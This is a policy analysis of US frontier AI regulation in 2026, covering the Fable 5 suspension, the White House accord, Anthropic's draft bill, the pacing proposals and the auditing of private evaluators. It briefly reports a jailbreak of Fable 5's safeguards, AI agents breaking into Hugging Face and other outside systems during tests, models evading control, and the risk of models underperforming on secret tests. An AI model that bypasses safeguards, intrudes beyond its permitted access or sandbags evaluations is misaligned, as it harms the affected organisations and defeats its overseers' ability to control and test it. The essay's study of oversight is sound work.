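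Under the order, the agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do. The order sets no date for public release, though news reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before it.

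The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it gives nobody rights they could enforce in court. It is also narrow. If Harrow, the invented developer, had a model that helped people plan a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, the order would not cover it.

On 4 August a handful of companies went to Washington to go through the draft framework. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the threshold, which models were included or who the trusted partners were. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

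The agencies have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't extend to the deadlines or the rules for choosing partners. A small developer can't plan for a review if it doesn't know whether the review applies to its model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its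 users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular product now needs a licence. Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy, identified the order to Anthropic as an "is informed" notice under the Export Control Reform Act. According to HSF Kramer, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to a frontier model.

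The order gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, reports that officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

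Anthropic objected that this was nothing new. When it repeated the work with other models, less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but Amazon and the government had the report and could check them. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

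On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported. His statement does not explain why a technique that also worked on older models had justified the suspension.

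### Was the improvised power good enough?

The argument for this approach is speed. Commerce acted three days after the release, whereas the FAA left the 737 MAX flying until a second crash. If Fable 5 had given criminals the full abilities of Mythos 5, a regulator that had to write a rule first would have acted too late. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a hostile analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government also got a better filter and more access to future models without waiting for Congress.

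But export controls are a poor fit for this danger, because they depend on who the user is. Suppose Harrow can check its customers' citizenship and receives the same order. An American criminal could keep using its model, while a Canadian hospital could not use it to look for weaknesses in its own software. Harrow would also have to lock out its own foreign engineers, who might be the people it needs to repair the filter. Fable 5 went offline for everybody only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect that data, so a second order might leave the model available to most Americans.

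The lack of reasons made the problem harder to fix, since a developer can't correct a fault that nobody has described. Anthropic has started to draft a scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points: how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first. Officials might have disagreed, but with a scale the two sides would have been arguing about evidence. A government that adopted such a scale should set the cut-off itself, because companies have a reason to set it too high.

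In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Albergotti (2026) pointed out that other developers would face the same restriction if the order was policy rather than retribution. The administration was already in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Neither HSF Kramer nor the Center for American Progress mentions an export order against any other developer, although Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could do the same things. This doesn't prove retaliation, because Fable 5 was built on a more capable model than GPT-5.5, and a government that wanted to punish Anthropic would probably have kept the controls on for longer than 18 days. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could have checked whether it treated developers equally.

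Anthropic did not go to court. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster and better results by negotiating. This is sensible advice for a company that loses revenue every day, but when companies negotiate instead of suing, no judge examines the government's reasons. A customer, the legal technology company Legion, did challenge the order in court after its teams in Canada lost access.

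The government acted quickly, but there is little evidence that its power was sufficient. Nobody has shown publicly that the suspension prevented an attack. The voluntary review also didn't cover the next serious incident, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test rather than after a release. There is a stronger case that the government acted arbitrarily, at least in its procedure. In its statement, Anthropic asked for a statute that would let the government block models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company in its position would naturally ask for this, but Anthropic had published much the same proposal two days before the order arrived.

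### Approval in practice

OpenAI, the next developer to release a major model, had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead, it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

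The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system. HSF Kramer is more cautious but also doubts that the review is voluntary when a company that stays out risks sudden export controls. Even before the Anthropic episode, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

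No licensing law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product in 90 minutes. A company in that position will wait for permission, so the request affected OpenAI much as a licensing requirement would have. However, this evidence comes from two companies in one summer. Meta had not submitted its models for review in June, and the reports of approval concern models that officials considered unusually good at hacking. Developers of other models may still be free to refuse.

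In some respects a real licence would be better for the companies, because under a licensing statute they would normally know the criteria and be able to challenge a refusal. The public would also have more protection against favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives his own party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a competitor of a company in which his family has invested. Because the framework is secret, outsiders would struggle to detect a real case.

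The White House has asked the staff of CAISI, who test the models, to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article from November. CAISI, which the administration had renamed CAISSI, had also stopped publishing its test results. Reporting to the White House weakens the separation between assessing evidence and making decisions, which McCray and colleagues found in the programmes that worked. Some people still hope it will bring the small, poorly funded centre more money and attention.

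### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, after a lunch at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with Trump. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, in official documents where the law allows.

The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking. Outsiders would assess this work, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that nobody announced a way to enforce these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start.

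The accord got dates on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies again. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place to "monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

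Under this timetable, the auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The standards are internal, so Harrow could write easy ones and pay an auditor to confirm that it met them. "Monitor model safety" could mean testing the models or only checking the paperwork. A company that misses the December date faces no stated penalty, but the government could embarrass it publicly. After the events of June, a company may also fear a harsher response.

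### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in technology. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI's risks, so its report is due in February 2027.

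The Force is not a regulator, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Its charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The charter also warns against overregulation, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported.

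The task force's leaders have nevertheless discussed more than self-policing. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify the results and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This would be a check on the companies if Congress or an existing statute gave officials access to company records.

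### Why Trump rejects binding rules

Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that Trump's main argument is that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. Clayton made the strongest version of this argument, saying that if an adversary gets there first, the United States faces greater risks and is less able to deal with them. This is a serious reason not to halt development. But the administration took Anthropic's best public model off the market for 18 days, so it accepts some delay when it considers the danger serious. The argument is also weak against rules that cause no delay, such as a duty to report incidents.

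He also questioned whether regulation is needed or even possible, praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and saying that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. But that complexity is a reason to hire experts, and the accord does rely on outside auditors. His own order also has the NSA judge how well models can hack.

Trump also expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. Clayton adds that consumer-protection and product-liability laws already cover the harm AI does. Prosecutors can pursue a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. But officials can't hold a developer responsible for an incident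 they never hear about. Clayton made this point after the news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, and said the Force was considering compulsory incident reports. The Force can only recommend such a duty, and Congress would probably have to pass one of the bills then before it to apply the duty to every frontier developer.

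## July to December 2026: companies ask for binding rules and Anthropic drafts a bill

In mid-2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* includes Meta among the companies whose models broke into outside systems, or tried to, during tests.

The incidents gave the companies a new reason to ask for binding rules, but both had already proposed such rules weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had proposed compulsory government tests in June, and Anthropic had proposed blocking power. After July, both companies paid more attention to models still being trained or tested, and Anthropic put its ideas into a bill.

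### OpenAI asks Congress for compulsory rules

On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national rules before it adjourned. Under such rules, a developer's duties depend on what its model can do. Eighteen months earlier, Lehane had offered the White House a voluntary partnership.

The duty to report incidents in OpenAI's June proposal mentioned only deployed models. Lehane now wanted developers to warn the victim promptly, in writing, if a model under development or evaluation got past an organisation's security and reached protected systems or data. That would cover a case like Hugging Face's. He also wanted developers to have to monitor their models for behaviour that breaks the limits people set, and to show that their safeguards work.

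He was less definite about stopping a model. He wrote that governments should establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose giving officials the power to order a developer to stop. He referred Congress to the June proposal, which leaves the decision to release a model with its developer.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills. Two concerned independent assessors and AI auditors, one protected young people who use companion chatbots, and one required DNA synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsements came too late to affect the wording but could still have influenced Governor Newsom. However, The Next Web reported that he signed two of the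 bills on the Tuesday, apparently the day before OpenAI's post.

The Next Web pointed out that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. This argument applies the theory of raising rivals' costs, which doesn't fit well here because Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups.

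The charge that OpenAI is selective about state laws has more support. OpenAI said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions, including the power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. Leading the Future, a political group that Greg Brockman helps fund with his own money, had pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. But OpenAI could object to criminal penalties and still want binding rules.

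### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

Three days after OpenAI's post, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents could do without instructions. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months, AI could be able to lead a swarm that takes over the whole internet. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also admitted that similar but less serious incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

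His plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work in a developer's offices with much the same access as employees. They would have badges and company computers, talk to staff directly, and publish their conclusions without the company editing them. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. An evaluator at Harrow, the invented developer, could then notice a dangerous agent before anyone planned a launch.

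In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant an exemption. The request is reasonable, but an exemption could also help the largest companies restrict competition for profit, so officials would need to supervise the talks and publish what the companies agreed. The last step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, including a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Amodei compared it to the treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

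Infobae objected that Anthropic had committed only to being monitored and had made slowing down depend on others. Anthropic may still be sincere, because even a careful developer may lose customers if it delays alone. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

### Who should set the standards

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. They asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent evaluations before a company uses a model internally or releases it, and a federal law that leaves states free to add stricter rules.

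The coalition argued that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about models escaping control. It accepted that the new voluntary commitments were progress, but pointed out that the companies decide how far those commitments go.

The June proposals had given developers much of the job that the coalition wanted officials to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on safety frameworks that each developer writes for itself. If Harrow writes in its framework that a filter is good enough when it stops 90 percent of attacks, an evaluator can check whether it does, but the public may have wanted 99 percent.

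The strongest objection to the coalition's demand is that officials know less than developers about what a test can measure, and ARI's letter does not explain how they would catch up. A law could let developers and evaluators propose test methods and have officials decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a judgement more about the public's interests than about engineering.

### What Anthropic's draft bill would do

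Anthropic had been negotiating over legislation since at least July. Newsquawk, citing a Punchbowl story based on unnamed sources, reported that three senators were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The dispute was reportedly over whether to make risk disclosure compulsory or give the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to stop an activity.

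On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft was private, so most accounts of it follow Politico's.

Developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to Commerce, as Business Today relates. Evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically examine each developer and its models. The government could stop a model only if it posed a risk that met all of these conditions:

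- the risk is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage;
- it comes from the creation or release of a biological weapon, from a cyberattack, or from the model evading its developer's control.

An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Commerce would then have to ask a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend its development, release or internal use. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* names the same court but wrongly calls it appellate. It is a trial court, so the judge could question the evaluator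 and Harrow's engineers directly.

### One finding, day by day

Suppose Harrow plans to launch a model on day 20, and its registered evaluator has just begun a periodic review.

- **Day 1.** The evaluator gets the model to write an attack that could shut down several hundred hospitals, and estimates the damage at $3 billion. It doesn't yet have to tell Commerce, because the 72 hours start only when it completes its assessment.
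- **Day 12.** The evaluator completes the assessment and concludes that the risk is imminent.
- **Day 15.** It reports to Commerce on the last permitted day.
- **Day 20.** Commerce's experts are still checking the finding, and Harrow launches the model.
- **Day 22.** Commerce asks the judge for a suspension. Harrow replies that its filter blocks the attack and that no criminal is known to have tried it, so nothing is imminent.
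- **Day 30.** The judge sides with Commerce. The public has had the model for ten days.

The dates after day 15 are guesses, because the reported clauses set no deadline for Commerce or the judge. Commerce could move faster, and a judge can issue a temporary order in an emergency. But the draft itself starts the 72-hour clock too late. If the clock started when the evaluator first found the attack, Commerce would know by day 4 and have 16 days to reach a judge before the launch.

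Commerce would have no case if the facts were slightly different. Nobody could suspend the model if the evaluator estimated the damage at $800 million and expected no deaths or serious injuries. Nobody could suspend it either if it helped people make nerve gas instead of attacking hospitals, because the reported list of causes includes biological weapons but not chemical ones.

The judge would also have to decide how to treat probability. A 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 deaths on average, twice the threshold. Yet a judge could easily find that an attack with a 1 percent chance of happening isn't imminent. Frontier AI's worst risks are mostly also unlikely, so the bill should say how likely the harm has to be.

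### How the draft compares with Anthropic's June framework

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the company's June framework. The reported clauses support this claim for developers' duties, but much less for the power to stop a model.

| | June framework | October draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as grounds for stopping a model |
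| When the government may stop a model | A required report or evaluation is missing, the evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time or access, or somebody found a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the threshold for casualties or damage |
| Who decides | An agency or a court, depending on the option legislators choose | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Emergencies | An agency could issue a temporary order that lapses unless a judge upholds it | No temporary agency order. Commerce cannot suspend a model by itself |
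| Who pays evaluators | Developers, possibly through government or pooled funding | Developers may pay directly, if the payment does not depend on the result |
| State law | Stays unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Federal law displaces state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

For the bill, Anthropic chose one of the June options, going to court for every suspension, and added a stricter test of danger. In June, an evaluator's finding of a significant risk of catastrophe could have been enough for the agency to act. Under the draft, the catastrophe would also have to be imminent. In the Harrow example, the most serious omission is the emergency order, which would have let Commerce hold back the launch on day 15 and go to the judge afterwards.

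The bill could still punish other violations with fines. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill lets the government "block or deter" dangerous releases. A fine would give Harrow a reason to hire a proper evaluator, but it wouldn't take the model away from someone already using it to attack hospitals.

### Does the draft contradict Anthropic's position on state law?

In June Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* argues that the draft bill contradicts this sentence because it would override some state laws.

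The charge as stated is wrong. The sentence describes what states should be able to do without a strong federal law, and the draft was meant to become such a law. Anthropic had also accepted in June that a strong enough federal law could displace state rules on the same specific functions. The draft would itself regulate disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so it stays within that limit.

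The draft is too weak to meet Anthropic's own June standard, so by that standard Anthropic should have left the state laws in place. The framework's strongest measures included an agency that could block a model because of a significant risk. The draft gives no agency that power and requires the risk to be imminent.

State legislators might still think the exchange worthwhile, because neither California nor New York can stop a launch under its present frontier law. But they would lose more later, because the three areas on the list cover most of what those two laws do. If Commerce enforced the federal rules weakly, the states could not step in with stricter ones. Business Today reports that Democrats in Congress have largely resisted such preemption.

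### Is the bar for stopping a model too high?

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the companies had disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government wouldn't have to wait for such a disaster, because the draft's test concerns future harm. Commerce could use a smaller incident as evidence of a larger one to come, but it would have to persuade the judge that the larger one was close.

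California's SB 53 uses similar figures, 50 casualties and $1 billion, to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess, and it requires the risk to be "material". High figures in a disclosure law spare companies from writing reports about minor dangers. In the draft, the figures would instead limit when the government can stop a model, and the word "imminent" would make that limit much tighter.

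Truthout sees a conflict of interest in letting developers pay the evaluators. The draft bill forbids payment tied to the result, but a developer could still pay a strict evaluator in full and hire a more lenient one the next year. Evaluators would know this, which would give them a reason to be lenient even without a written agreement. The Commerce Department's register of evaluators would help only if officials removed those who missed obvious dangers.

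The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had given Anthropic a strong reason to want limits on the government's power. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to show a judge that the two models threatened an imminent catastrophe. It would probably have lost if, as Anthropic reported, older models could do the same things. The requirement would protect every developer, including Anthropic's competitors, from a president who wanted to punish them.

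Barring every other agency is harder to justify. It would prevent a hostile official from bypassing the judge, but if the clause is as broad as the reports suggest, it might also prevent a health regulator from blocking a model that gives hospitals wrong doses. Congress could avoid this by limiting the clause to catastrophic risks and leaving other agencies their usual powers.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", The Straits Times reported. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic offered nothing. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could stop the release of a model the government had found dangerous, while OpenAI's June design let the developer release it anyway. Bullock also considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. Anthropic later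 said it would revise the draft.

### What Amodei asked for on 30 November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them:

- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release.
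- A government agency, or outsiders it licenses, would test models. Officials could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could block a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

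This goes well beyond the October draft. "Unacceptable" is a lower threshold than an imminent catastrophe, and officials could act while Harrow was still training its model. This standard also gives them more discretion, so the clear procedures Amodei wants would matter more.

Amodei also changed his emphasis on state law. He wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. "Primarily" and "most" allow some preemption, but the October list would be hard to reconcile with that position because it covers so much of what state frontier laws do. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the AI law.

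The new requests came after Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company that offers more when a law becomes more likely may be trying to prevent a stronger one. But without waiting for Congress, Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself.

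The delay is better evidence than the essay, since a competitor could use those weeks to catch up, but the delay is still modest. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press article, reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes about 26 weeks less, and the delay adds back six of those weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which suggests investors didn't expect a heavy loss, though the shares were recovering from a fall the week before.

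Critics attacked the proposal from opposite sides. Terry (2026) complained in the conservative *National Review* article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei was asking the government to impose his rules on all his competitors. Representative Greg Casar thought the rules far too weak and wanted to ban AI that people can't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the risk assessments but doubted that a law could stop a company from writing them only to satisfy officials. He noted that Anthropic already has one document for California's SB 53 and a separate policy of its own.

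### OpenAI's call for common limits

OpenAI published its own appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

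They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A model that always gives the correct token a 1 in 5 chance has a perplexity of 5, and a better model that gives it a 1 in 4 chance has a perplexity of 4. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using perplexity alongside other measures, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

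Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not go out of date when better training methods cut the compute a model needs. But if Harrow trained a finished model further on hacking tasks, the model might become much more dangerous without predicting ordinary text any better, so the other measurements would be needed to detect the change.

OpenAI had asked Congress for compulsory rules in September, but it addressed its November appeal to other developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the appeal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Who checks is especially important with this measure, because a model that has seen the test text during training will predict it too well. Somebody independent of the developers would have to keep the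 text secret and run the test.

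## Independent evaluators as part of the regulator

A legislature could decide what result it wants and have an agency license independent private bodies to test whether developers achieve it. Those bodies could replace an outdated test in a week, without a change in the law.

### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020) worked out a version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, first released in December 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. They returned to the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which a law journal published in 2026.

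Under their plan, the government sets an outcome, such as the maximum share of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system may approve. Companies and nonprofits then apply for licences to act as private regulators, and have to show that they can achieve the outcome. Every bank must hire one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the banks that hire it and penalises those that break the rules. To monitor a bank, it might build software that continually samples the bank's transactions. The government audits the private regulators and can revoke the licence of one that fails to achieve the outcome.

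Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements, so they often hand the work to standards bodies. But industry dominates many of those bodies, and the work involves value choices, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product. To address both problems, Clark and Hadfield would leave these choices to the government and the methods to the private regulators. These regulators would be independent of the developers and compete with one another, unlike Google's proposed FARO, which would be a single body with industry representatives on its board.

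Competition is supposed to attract money and talent to regulation. A private regulator that found a quicker or cheaper way to detect dangerous models would win customers. It could also hold licences from several countries, so a developer might satisfy all of them with one set of tests.

But a developer may prefer a private regulator that finds fewer problems. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government audit results and set the market's rules, so that private regulators can compete on cost and method but not on how much harm they allow. This works only if officials can detect leniency. Suppose a private regulator earns an extra $4 million a year by being lenient with Harrow, the invented developer, and similar customers. If losing its licence would cost it $40 million, leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is at least 10 percent a year.

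Officials could probably make the chance that high for payment fraud, because losses show up in a bank's accounts, but catastrophes are too rare. If lenient checks led to one catastrophe every 50 years, and officials noticed the leniency only then, the annual chance of losing the licence would be about 2 percent. A clean record wouldn't prove much. Even if each of five developers had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, their private regulator would have a 46 percent chance (0.95^15) of getting through three years without one.

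Clark and Hadfield discuss two warnings from other industries, the Boeing 737 MAX and the credit ratings issued before the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments, and the banks selling those investments paid for the ratings. Clark and Hadfield find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in the approved bodies that regulate British lawyers. They don't claim their model would work everywhere.

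### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on how to keep private auditors honest comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Normally each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of a sample of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

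Under the normal arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as they would if auditors were inventing numbers to please their customers.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had good reason to respond to an honest report because the state regulator could order a plant to close.

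The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also covered one state, where the old system was working very badly. The evidence is still unusually strong because the researchers compared similar plants and measured the pollution themselves instead of trusting the reports.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is much the same when an AI developer chooses and pays its evaluator. An agency could collect a fee from every frontier developer, pool the money and assign evaluators itself. It could do this without understanding the models well. It would have to exclude any evaluator that had recently worked for the developer, which would limit its choice if there were only a handful of evaluators.

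The repeat measurements are much harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure smoke from the same chimney and compare its reading with the auditor's, but there is no agreed measurement of how dangerous an AI model is. Suppose Harrow's evaluator gets past the filter in 2 percent of attempts and a second team does so in 9 percent. The first evaluator may have been lenient, or the second team may be better at hacking.

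An agency could still check parts of the work. It could have another team rerun some of the evaluator's tests with the same prompts and settings, which would reveal invented results. It could also plant a weakness in a model and see which evaluators find it. An evaluator that missed obvious weaknesses would lose its licence long before a catastrophe exposed its failures. But these checks can't show whether the evaluator looked for the right dangers.

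A compliance audit, which determines whether a developer followed stated rules, is easier to check. A second auditor can read the same records and see whether Harrow ran a required test before launch.

### California's SB 813

In February 2025, before the June 2026 company proposals, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a California bill that resembled a regulatory market. Private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations would have certified AI systems. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes a legal presumption that could have shielded developers from liability if they were sued over a certified model.

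Suppose hackers use a certified Harrow model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues Harrow. The presumption would favour Harrow, and the hospital would have to overcome it. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. It would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them, because its certificate would have protected them in court just as well as a strict certifier's.

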